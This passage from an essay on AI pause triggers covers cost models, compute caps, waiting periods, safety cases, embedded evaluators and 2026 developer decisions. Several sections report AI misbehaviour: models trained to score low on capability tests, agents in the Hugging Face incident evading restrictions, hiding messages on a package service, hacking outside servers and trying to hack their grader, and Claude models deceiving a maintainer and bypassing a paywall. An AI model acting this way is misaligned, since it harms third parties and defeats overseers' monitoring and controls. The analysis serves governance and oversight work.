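Suppose a precise test for dangerous models costs $50 million to develop and $1 million to run on each model. A general duty of care costs $5 million to draft, plus $10 million per model for experts to decide whether the model meets it. For five models, both approaches cost $55 million. For more than five, the test is cheaper as long as it stays valid. If progress in AI means a new test has to be developed after every three models, the general duty is cheaper.

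Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, so a rule can have many exceptions and a standard can be simple. A simple rule will stop some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Adding detail can reduce both errors, but at a higher cost. A trigger could therefore combine several tests and still be fixed in advance.

Legal standards are flexible, but an independent judge or official usually keeps that flexibility in check by deciding whether someone has met the standard. When OpenAI's framework relies on "holistic judgment", OpenAI has the same flexibility but makes that decision itself.

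### What happens to the work nobody measures

A verifiable trigger draws attention to whatever it measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina even gave her pupils answers to the state's test.

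In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage can be the best contract even if there is an accurate measure of performance and people respond strongly to incentives. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same person's time.

A developer that must pause when its model does well on a published biology test has a reason to train the model to do badly on it. The developer may also move safety researchers away from looking for unfamiliar dangers, because that work doesn't affect whether it has to pause. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests separating the jobs, giving one person the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the rest. For instance, an outside institute could run the published test while the developer pays its own researchers from a protected budget to search for new dangers.

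### A model with one developer

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

A new AI model is dangerous with probability *p*, and releasing a dangerous model causes harm *H*. A pause costs *C* and prevents the harm. The developer bears a share *s* of the harm, and other people bear the rest. The trigger misses a share *m* of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for a share *f* of safe ones. The average loss includes the harm and the cost of pauses, whoever bears them.

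Assume that the developer can always tell whether a model is dangerous. It still pauses only if its own share of the harm, *sH*, is greater than *C*. Otherwise it never pauses, and the average loss is *pH*. With the trigger, the average loss is

*p*[*mH* + (1 − *m*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)*fC*.

The trigger does better than never pausing when

*p*(1 − *m*)(*H* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*fC*.

The left side is what correct pauses save, and the right side is what false alarms cost. Suppose *p* = 0.1, *H* = 100, *C* = 5, *m* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2:

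| Who or what decides | Average loss per model |
|---|---|
| A developer that bears 2% of the harm | 10 |
| A developer that bears 10% of the harm | 0.5 |
| The trigger | 4.25 |
| A rule to pause for every model | 5 |

A developer that bears 2% of the harm compares a loss of 2 with a pause that costs 5, so it releases every dangerous model. A developer that bears 10% compares 10 with 5 and pauses exactly when it should. Both have perfect information, but the trigger is much better than the first developer's judgement and much worse than the second's.

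With these numbers, the trigger is only slightly better than pausing every time. It is also better than never pausing only if more than about 1.5% of models are dangerous. Below that, the losses from false alarms would outweigh the losses that correct pauses prevented. A trigger that makes sense for a developer's most capable models could therefore be wasteful for minor updates.

Most of the pauses would also look like mistakes. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The trigger stops 70 of them, but it also stops 180 of the 900 safe ones, so only 28% of the models it stops are dangerous. Pausing is still better for society, because releasing a model that sets off the trigger causes an average harm of 28, while a pause costs 5. But a developer that bears 10% of the harm, and knows only that the trigger has fired, expects to lose just 2.8 by continuing, so it would rather continue than pause.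 The trigger therefore protects people only if the developer cannot easily override it.

A purely selfish developer has little reason to adopt the trigger. If it bears 2% of the harm, adopting the trigger raises its average loss from 0.2 to 1.31, mostly because of the pauses. It would need to gain more than 1.11 in some other way, such as from customers who trust it more. Founders who care about all of the harm could also adopt a trigger because they expect later managers to care less.

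### When a rival may cause the same harm

The calculation so far assumes that a pause prevents all the harm. If the same harm follows anyway with probability *r*, because a rival releases a similar model, a correct pause saves (1 − *r*)*H* − *C* instead of *H* − *C*. The trigger's average loss then rises to 4.25 + 7*r*, which is 7.75 if *r* is 0.5 and 10.55 if *r* is 0.9. When *r* is above about 0.82, the trigger does worse than never pausing.

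Rivals can undermine a developer's judgement before they undermine the trigger. A developer that bears 10% of the harm stops pausing once *r* exceeds 0.5, because it then expects a pause to save it less than 5. If *r* is 0.6, relying on its judgement leads to an average loss of 10, compared with 8.45 under the trigger. Competition can therefore strengthen the case for a binding commitment, but only until pausing alone achieves too little to be worthwhile.

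A trigger that binds only one developer makes most sense when that developer has a clear lead. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, calls using the extra time for safety "burning a lead". He distinguishes this from "dropping out of the race", when a developer stops even though it will fall behind. In the model, *r* stays low as long as the pause is shorter than the lead, but the lead may be short if everyone else is racing.

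If *r* is very high, only a shared trigger makes sense. Suppose two developers have similar models, *r* is 0.9 if only one of them pauses and zero if both do, and each pause adds 5 to the loss. If the trigger applies to both developers, the average loss is 5.5, even with both pauses counted. If only one has the trigger, the average loss is 10.55, and if neither does, it is 10. Each developer's best promise might therefore be to pause when the trigger is met if the other has accepted the same trigger, provided both can check this.

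Such an agreement is easier to sustain when the developers bear more of the harm. When the danger is certain, each developer does better to pause, whatever the other does, if it bears more than 50% of the harm. If it bears between 5% and 50%, it does better to do the same as the other. If it bears less than 5%, it does better to continue whatever the other does, so an agreement would need a penalty.

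Carlsmith describes a version of the middle case, which game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the country making the decision builds it and 60% if its competitor does, but 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor rushes, holding back raises the risk by 10 percentage points. If the competitor holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 points, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning.

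In a stag hunt, reliable information about what the other side is doing can be enough to keep both sides from racing. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will race can make it do so. But he notes that a participant who does not believe in the danger may race whatever the others do. Restraining that participant would take a penalty or some other outside constraint, not just inspections.

### Conditions that favour a trigger

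The one-developer example gives a turning point for each of the main conditions:

| Condition | When the trigger does better |
|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | The developer bears less than 5% of the harm |
| Low trust | Outsiders are less than about 61% sure that the developer would pause for a dangerous model |
| A good proxy for danger | The test misses fewer than about 90% of dangerous models |
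| Cheap checking | Checking costs less than 5.75 per model |
| Costly delay in deciding | More than 37.5% of the harm occurs before a willing developer decides |

The figures for the proxy and for checking compare the trigger with a developer that never pauses. The 90% is so high only because the harm is twenty times the cost of a pause. If the harm were four times the cost, the trigger could miss no more than 40%. The figure for delay assumes that the trigger works immediately, which would not be true of a laboratory trial that takes months.

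The figure for trust is based on a trigger that replaces the developer's judgement. It is usually better to make the trigger a minimum, so that the developer must pause when it fires and may also pause when it does not. A willing developer would then catch the dangerous models that the trigger missed, and the average loss would be 1.4, which is 0.9 more than with its judgement alone because of the false alarms. With an unwilling developer, the trigger still reduces the average loss by 5.75. Outsiders should therefore want the trigger as a minimum unless they are more than about 86% sure that the developer would pause without it.

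A more general model, in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016), supports the conditions on conflicting interests and cheap checking. In this model, someone must delegate a decision to a better-informed agent who prefers more of something, such as spending, than is best for the person delegating. If their interests matched, it would be best to give the agent complete freedom. When their interests differ and an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause: the agent may choose anything up to a limit and exceed it only if an audit shows this is justified.

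For example, suppose the highest safe capability for a developer's model is 40, 60 or 80 on some scale. The developer knows which it is, but always wants to go 10 higher. A regulator sets a limit of 60 and offers an audit that would let the developer build to exactly the safe level. If the safe level is 40, the developer builds to 50 and avoids the audit, which would hold it to 40. If the safe level is 60, it builds to the limit. If the safe level is 80, it asks for an audit and gets permission to build to 80. The regulator pays for an audit only in the last case, but has to tolerate a model 10 above the safe level in the first.

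This is a stricter kind of escape clause than those in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, because the developer has to prove its case to someone else. Halac and Yared also find that it is never best to audit everyone, however cheap audits are. When audits are more expensive, auditing only intermediate cases can be better, but only if the person delegating can stick to decisions that look inefficient after the audit. If they cannot, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile. A government that tends to give way under pressure would therefore do better with a threshold and an escape clause.

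This is hard to apply to AI mainly because Halac and Yared assume that the agent knows the truth and that an audit reveals it perfectly. A developer may not know how dangerous its model is, and an audit may be inconclusive. The escape clause therefore needs to specify what happens when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's biology trials. Keeping the limit in place in such cases would put the burden of proof on the developer.

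### Conditions that favour judgement

A trigger cannot detect a danger that nobody thought to test for. If half of the dangerous models in the example were dangerous in some unfamiliar way, the trigger would miss 65% of them instead of 30%, and its average loss would rise from 4.25 to about 7.6. A willing developer that recognized the new danger would still lose only 0.5, while an unwilling one would still lose 10 even if it understood the danger well. Novel risks are a reason to rely on expert judgement, but the experts need not work for the developer.

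Measures that a developer can manipulate are a more serious problem. Suppose the developer trains its models to score low on a test for dangerous capabilities, so that the trigger misses 90% of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm. If nothing else changed, the trigger would still do slightly better than never pausing, with an average loss of 9.05. But if preparing for the test also took researchers away from other safety work, and the share of dangerous models rose from 10% to 15%, the average loss would be about 13.6, which is worse than having no rule. People who treated a low score as proof of safety would add to the damage.

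An outside tester could make manipulation harder by keeping some of the tasks secret. The public would then have to trust the tester, because no one else could repeat the test. That may still be a good trade-off if the tester has no financial interest in the result.

Fast change also favours judgement, because a precise test can become obsolete before it has been useful enough to justify developing it. But it makes slow decisions more dangerous, because expert reviews can fall behind new models, as Anthropic's biology trials did. An interim rule could help by using a simple trigger to stop release for a fixed period while experts decide whether the danger is real. The trigger would not have to be very accurate if the period were short enough that false alarms did little harm.

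### What the model leaves out

A pause reduces danger only if someone uses the time to make the model safer, whereas the example assumes that pausing is enough. Carlsmith argues that how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it starts. He weighs that rate against the benefits of safe superintelligence that a delay would postpone. Safe superintelligence might end most ordinary deaths, now about 0.75% of the world's population a year, and remove other threats to civilization, which he puts at roughly 0.1% a year. On those assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A trigger therefore needs a condition for ending the pause as well as one for starting it.

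The model also uses the same value for the developer's loss from a pause and society's loss. Sales that go to a rival are a loss to the developer but may be only a small loss to society. If society's loss from the pause in the example were only 2, the trigger's average loss would fall from 4.25 to 3.5, while the developer would be just as reluctant to pause. But delaying a medical model could harm patients far more than it harms the company that built it.

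The numbers stay fixed, whereas a real developer would learn from each pause. Records of false alarms could help it improve the test, but they could also help it build models that narrowly avoid the trigger. The developer might also split a large advance into smaller releases that each fall short of the trigger. A trigger based on the total change since the last full assessment would be harder to avoid this way than one based on the change in each release.

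Finally, averaging makes a small chance of an enormous harm equivalent to a certain smaller one. That may be reasonable for losses that insurance or later profits can repair, but extinction is irreversible. People who give extra weight to avoiding irreversible harm should accept more false alarms than these calculations suggest.

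## Which triggers an outsider can check

A trigger's error rates are hard to establish for a real model, though they are easy to assume in an example. In 2026, developers and their critics argued mainly about what a trigger should measure, and their proposals fall into five designs. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, depends on whether outside reviewers accept it. A compute cap limits the computing power a developer may use for an activity such as improving its models. A waiting period bars a model from a stated use, such as building its successor, for a fixed time after training. An incident-based trigger requires a response after a specified event, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers.

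| Design | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could game it | How closely it tracks danger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Performance on set tests | Testers with access to the model | Train the model to do badly, or test it half-heartedly | Fairly closely, where a good test exists | Slow trials and false alarms |
| Safety case | Strength of an argument | Expert reviewers with inside access | Select evidence or friendly reviewers | Most closely in theory, poorly while the science is young | Expert time, and a delay of unknown length |
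| Compute cap | Computing spent on improving models | Auditors with logs and access to the machines | Mislabel research or hide machines | Loosely | Slower progress, even on safe models |
| Waiting period | A model's age and what the company uses it for | Auditors with logs | Mislabel research, or improve models in small steps | Loosely | Slower research |
| Incident-based trigger | Whether an event happened | Victims, investigators and evaluators | Look less hard, or define incidents narrowly | Closely, but only after something has gone wrong | Little until an incident occurs |

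### When a measurement straddles the threshold

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes an early scheme based on capability thresholds. A developer whose model failed a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work, and they would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Such a scheme needs tests with clear results, which can be hard to get. In autumn 2026 METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If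 a rule required a pause at 2, experts could defend either pausing or continuing. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also uses a doubling, although it compares progress with a different baseline.

A developer and an evaluator could agree on the benchmarks, models and formula before seeing any results. An outsider could then check the answer, but the agreement would not show that 2 was the right place to stop. The agreement would also need regular revision, because benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, which was already happening to Anthropic's benchmarks.

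A single cut-off also lets a company report only whether its estimate is above or below it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two statements are compatible, but only readers of the private version could tell how close Anthropic thought it was to the cut-off. Publishing the estimate with its range would have given outsiders much more information, with little downside for Anthropic.

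### Reviewing a safety case

Under a capability threshold, someone has to show that a model is dangerous enough to require a pause. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must stop unless it can persuade reviewers that continuing is safe enough. This is attractive when test results are ambiguous, as they were in Anthropic's biology trials, because the developer can no longer continue by default.

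METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report shows how difficult a reviewer's job can be. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

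If the report had been a safety case whose rejection could stop work, a strict reviewer would have rejected it and halted an apparently safe model, while a reviewer who considered all the evidence would have let the model through despite the poor argument. But the absence of alarming public reports was informative only because Anthropic had already released the model, so a reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

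Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a numerical version, in which independent assessors would hold each company below a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11% over a year. Present methods could hardly distinguish that from a monthly risk of 3%, which would come to about 31% over a year. Lifland and colleagues still consider this the best design if a government could carry it out well, partly because companies would have a reason to agree on safer but less efficient methods that lower each company's assessed risk.

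Institutions that could check triggers from outside barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal by OpenAI in June and found that the company had described its request to override state laws in much more detail than its measurement methods, its thresholds or the bodies that would assess them.

### Waiting for an incident

One advantage of using an incident as a trigger is that the victim usually has its own records. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Hugging Face did not have to rely on OpenAI to know that something had happened.

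If a rule applies only after serious harm, the response comes late. In September, Amodei wrote that he worried a more capable swarm with similar aims could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a rule might first apply to an incident of that size. A better rule would apply to certain kinds of behaviour even when they did little harm.

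Someone would then have to decide which behaviour counts. Bot Mutiny reports two candidates from Anthropic. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, although the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia without being asked. A rule about deceiving outsiders would cover the first case and a rule about unauthorized access would cover the second, but a rule about damage might cover neither.

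A developer that must stop after an incident also has a reason to look less hard for incidents. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) similarly objects that blocking dangerous releases might lead companies to avoid cybersecurity tests in which their models could misbehave. A lighter penalty for incidents that developers find and report themselves would reduce this problem, but they would still prefer ambiguous logs to clear ones.

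### How a compute disclosure works

Computing power is easier to measure than how dangerous an AI system is. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can examine how many operations machines perform and how the machines are connected, and that only a few companies have enough machines to matter. This makes computing power a natural target for pacing, the deliberate slowing of growth in AI capabilities without stopping it.

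The most detailed proposal is Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which Larsen and Dean published for the AI Futures Project in November 2026. It has four stages:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its machines in a database. An entry for a research job might show that a named employee used 400 chips for ten days, or 96,000 chip-hours, to train a particular model on particular data.
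2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. If one chip does twice the work of the standard chip, those 96,000 hours count as 192,000. AI classifiers and human staff then decide which jobs contributed to capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in use.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the share of its computing that went to each purpose, such as serving customers, checking for misuse, capabilities research and other research.
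4. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure against the logs.

The percentages in Larsen and Dean's charts, including the 64% for capabilities research, are invented examples, not estimates for any real company. The example also counts customer use as capabilities work if the company later trains on it, which raises the capabilities total to about 66%.

The basic version relies heavily on the company's own logs. Larsen and Dean accept that it would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive. If this means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than it reported.

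A stronger check would depend less on the company's honesty. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network and capture evidence of what the machines are doing. The company would keep these records and give the verifier only a signed hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if the company altered the record. Later, the verifier would choose records at random, and the company would have to open them inside a secure system that revealed only what both sides had agreed to disclose. This would protect business secrets and customers' data, but the design is still only a proposal.

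Random checks can detect mislabelling even when it is rare. If a company mislabelled 1% of its computing hours, a random sample of 300 hours would include at least one mislabelled hour about 95% of the time. This helps only if the records cover every machine and the verifier can recognize a mislabelled job.

### Where capabilities research ends

Capabilities research is hard to recognize because much research serves two purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Larsen and Dean classify work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

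Suppose a company spends 12% of its computing on work everyone calls capabilities research and another 10% on work that serves both capabilities and safety. Under a 15% cap on capabilities research, it complies if the mixed work doesn't count, but reaches 22% if it does. A broad definition of capabilities research discourages some useful safety research, while a narrow one lets a company do capabilities research under another name. Larsen and Dean reply that the exact line matters little as long as work outside the cap cannot improve capabilities much. But someone still has to judge how much a given project improves them.

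Lifland and colleagues suggest a way around this. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. The auditor would check whether the research was published instead of judging its purpose. A company could still do capabilities research in the 25%, but it would gain much less because its rivals could read the results. But publication could also spread dangerous discoveries, and the exceptions meant to prevent this would bring back some of the arguments about how to classify research.

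A cap on the share of computing also becomes looser as a company's total computing grows. If that total doubles every year, a company that cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its computing would be back to the original amount in about two years. Westover's suggested cap, 10% of a company's computing spending at the end of 2026, avoids this because the baseline stays fixed.

### What a waiting period delays

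A waiting period depends on a date, which is easier to check than a research project's purpose. To prevent a rapid cycle in which each model builds the next with little human understanding, Amodei proposes that a significantly more capable model should not help build later models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months, and Westover prefers six.

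Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the last, but a rule makes them wait 75 days before using it. The work they do in that time would have taken 62.5 days with the new model, so they lose 12.5 days per generation, or about two months over five generations. With a 14-day wait, they would lose 2.3 days per generation, or a little under two weeks over five. If each model instead doubled their speed, they would lose 37.5 days per generation to a 75-day wait, so the same rule would slow research more as AI became more useful for it.

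The AI Futures Project has modelled real proposals in much more detail. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimates for waiting periods and a delayed training run, and Larsen and Dean give the estimate for the cap.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |
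| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months until full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks until the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The estimates for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain. The estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait also assume, generously, that the rule applies to every small improvement. The estimate of a year from the cap is rough, and Larsen and Dean have little confidence in any particular detail of their proposal. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining run is slightly too low. All the estimates come from one group that wants AI development to slow down, and they use different milestones, so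 they are better for comparing orders of magnitude than for ranking the measures precisely.

The estimate for the 14-day wait matters because Anthropic has adopted that wait as an experiment. The estimate depends on the company keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, which a short trial does not guarantee.

A developer could weaken a waiting period by improving its models in many small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. An auditor would also need to know which model each research job used, which Larsen and Dean's database would record. They call such disclosures highly desirable for rules of this kind, because without them a company could follow the rule on most of its machines and ignore it on the rest.

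### Judging the model or limiting the inputs

Westover objects to making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. Complicated arguments would also give regulators and auditors room to favour one company over another.

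He would object even if the reviewers were perfect. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Blocking a release also doesn't stop spies from stealing the methods behind it. And rivals have more reason to believe a company that gives something up by slowing down now than one that promises to stop later.

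Amodei's approach relies more on judging individual models. He favours blocking the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, and he also wants waiting periods and embedded evaluators. One advantage is that a company can shorten its delay by making its model safer, which it can't do under a fixed cap. In September he argued that current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal about alignment from them, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

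Westover's preferred limits ignore how safe a model is, and this is the best objection to them. A 15% cap allows a company with excellent monitoring and a company with none to do the same amount of capabilities research. The careless company could also comply fully and then release a dangerous model. Westover wants a mature science of risk assessment and considers input limits a stopgap until it exists. But he also warns that safety cases could hold back AI for too long, and so could a stopgap that includes a possible cap of zero.

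The main weakness of Amodei's approach is that it depends on good judgement. In May, METR found that a conclusion was probably right although the argument for it was weak. Reviewers might in future be persuaded by an argument whose conclusion is wrong. Lifland nonetheless agrees that government should be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks for the public. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether to rely on risk assessments now than about whether anyone should make them.

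Politics may decide which design comes first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes input limits, safety gates (standards that developers must meet before going further) and speed limits on progress itself. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, and he would combine all three in sequence. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing from research to customers. Leicht also warns that if nobody has a workable plan when politicians become alarmed, they may shut down a company or ban new models.

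Leicht's warning is a good reason to prepare, but a company's ready agreement to a limit is weak evidence that the limit will work. Leicht says that input limits seem fairly easy to game. Companies are also more willing to accept a cap when they would give up little, and he says cynics might note that Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs.

Combining the designs can offset their individual weaknesses. A waiting period or a cap could set a minimum that applies whatever the reviewers think, and a safety review could lengthen the delay but never shorten it. Pressure on the reviewers would then do less damage, because they could not reduce the minimum. The drawback is that some safe models would be delayed unnecessarily.

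### What embedded evaluators can verify

All five designs work better if someone outside the company's chain of command can see its records. That person could be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

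Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team this access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, but it decides what falls within them. These terms are better than those of METR's earlier review of the August Risk Report, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

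Embedded evaluators are most useful for questions they can settle with records or experiments, such as whether a company ran a promised test, when staff began using a model and whether a safeguard works. During a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Evaluators need to return to check that the problems they found have been fixed.

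METR's first long assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and began before the public announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing, headcount and unreleased models. They learned, for example, when a model that Anthropic never released had become available to most employees. An auditor enforcing a waiting period would need this kind of information. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it had to rely on Anthropic's test results.

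Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may be innocent, such as the difficulty of classifying work that serves both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the company's compute allocation and having embedded evaluators monitor measures of this kind. A compute cap would depend on this check, and outsiders cannot rely on it to enforce the cap if the company can cancel it.

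A second problem was that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, although METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

A narrow trigger would reduce this conflict. An evaluator can report whether a company stayed below 15%, or waited 60 days, without revealing how it trains its models. Explaining why AI progress has doubled takes far more detail. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators publish only their conclusions, nobody can tell good evaluators from friendly ones. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence.

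*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes unequivocally that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. METR also reported that a member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

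METR's conduct since Gyges wrote in September answers part of the criticism. In November it said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold in July, and explained how much evidence was missing. It had also criticized the February report sharply. An organization that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have done this. But METR can be honest and still be too small to notice everything that matters, and its conflict of interest remains even when disclosed.

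The comparison with banking is weakest on the balance of power, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, while Anthropic can decline individual requests and could end the arrangement. METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

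## When developers accepted a commercial cost in 2026

A company that always gave in to commercial pressure would never delay a model it could sell or refuse a customer it could serve, but OpenAI and Anthropic between them did both in 2026. These decisions gave outside evaluators some restraint to verify. Most of the costs were modest, though, and a capability threshold written in advance applied in only one case.

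| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Trigger or judgement | Who could verify it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic kept its limits on military use | Usage terms already in place | The Pentagon, as the customer | A contract worth up to $200 million, and perhaps sales to defence contractors |
| From April | Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models | Judgement | Customers, who could see what they were unable to buy | Some general sales |
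| July and August | OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident | Judgement | Mainly OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and almost six weeks for the largest run |
| August and September | OpenAI delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra | A written threshold, applied by OpenAI | Outside testers, in part | A few weeks, plus computing power for monitoring |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement | Outsiders could see that no release followed, but not the test results | Sales until a replacement was ready |
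| November | Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | Judgement | Embedded evaluators, in part | Six weeks or more on a future model |

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's training pause

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models got around their restrictions. The agents used a service for installing software packages as a shared message board, leaving files there for one another, and made it send requests to the internet for them. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not realize what the agents were doing. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests.

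By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Many were stuck on a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents started looking for solutions on other companies' systems. They found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts, combined them with previously unknown software flaws, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them.

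Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were involved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which it does not name. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. At the time, it monitored many of its training runs in a similar way, but not these tests.

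OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the breach and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, almost six weeks after it discovered the breach. Smaller runs soon resumed, and Fortune reports that other research and work on products continued. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

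The Preparedness Framework bases its requirements on a model's capabilities rather than on incidents, so OpenAI's managers decided how long the pause lasted. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated why the agents had misbehaved, but outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's account of which training runs had stopped. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but gave no figure.

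The pause was also in OpenAI's interest. By 19 July the agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Even a company that cared only about its own property would have wanted to fix that before training stronger models on the same systems. The incident shows that OpenAI would interrupt training to deal with an immediate threat to its own systems, which is a weaker test than a danger mainly to other people would be.

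Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got past safeguards and reached the internet without authorization. OpenAI's posts describe a delay with the same cause in July and August. Either Lotz gives a later date for the same delay, or OpenAI had to pause again within two months, which would be a reason to doubt that the first pause had solved the problem.

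### Whether Astra's release met OpenAI's framework

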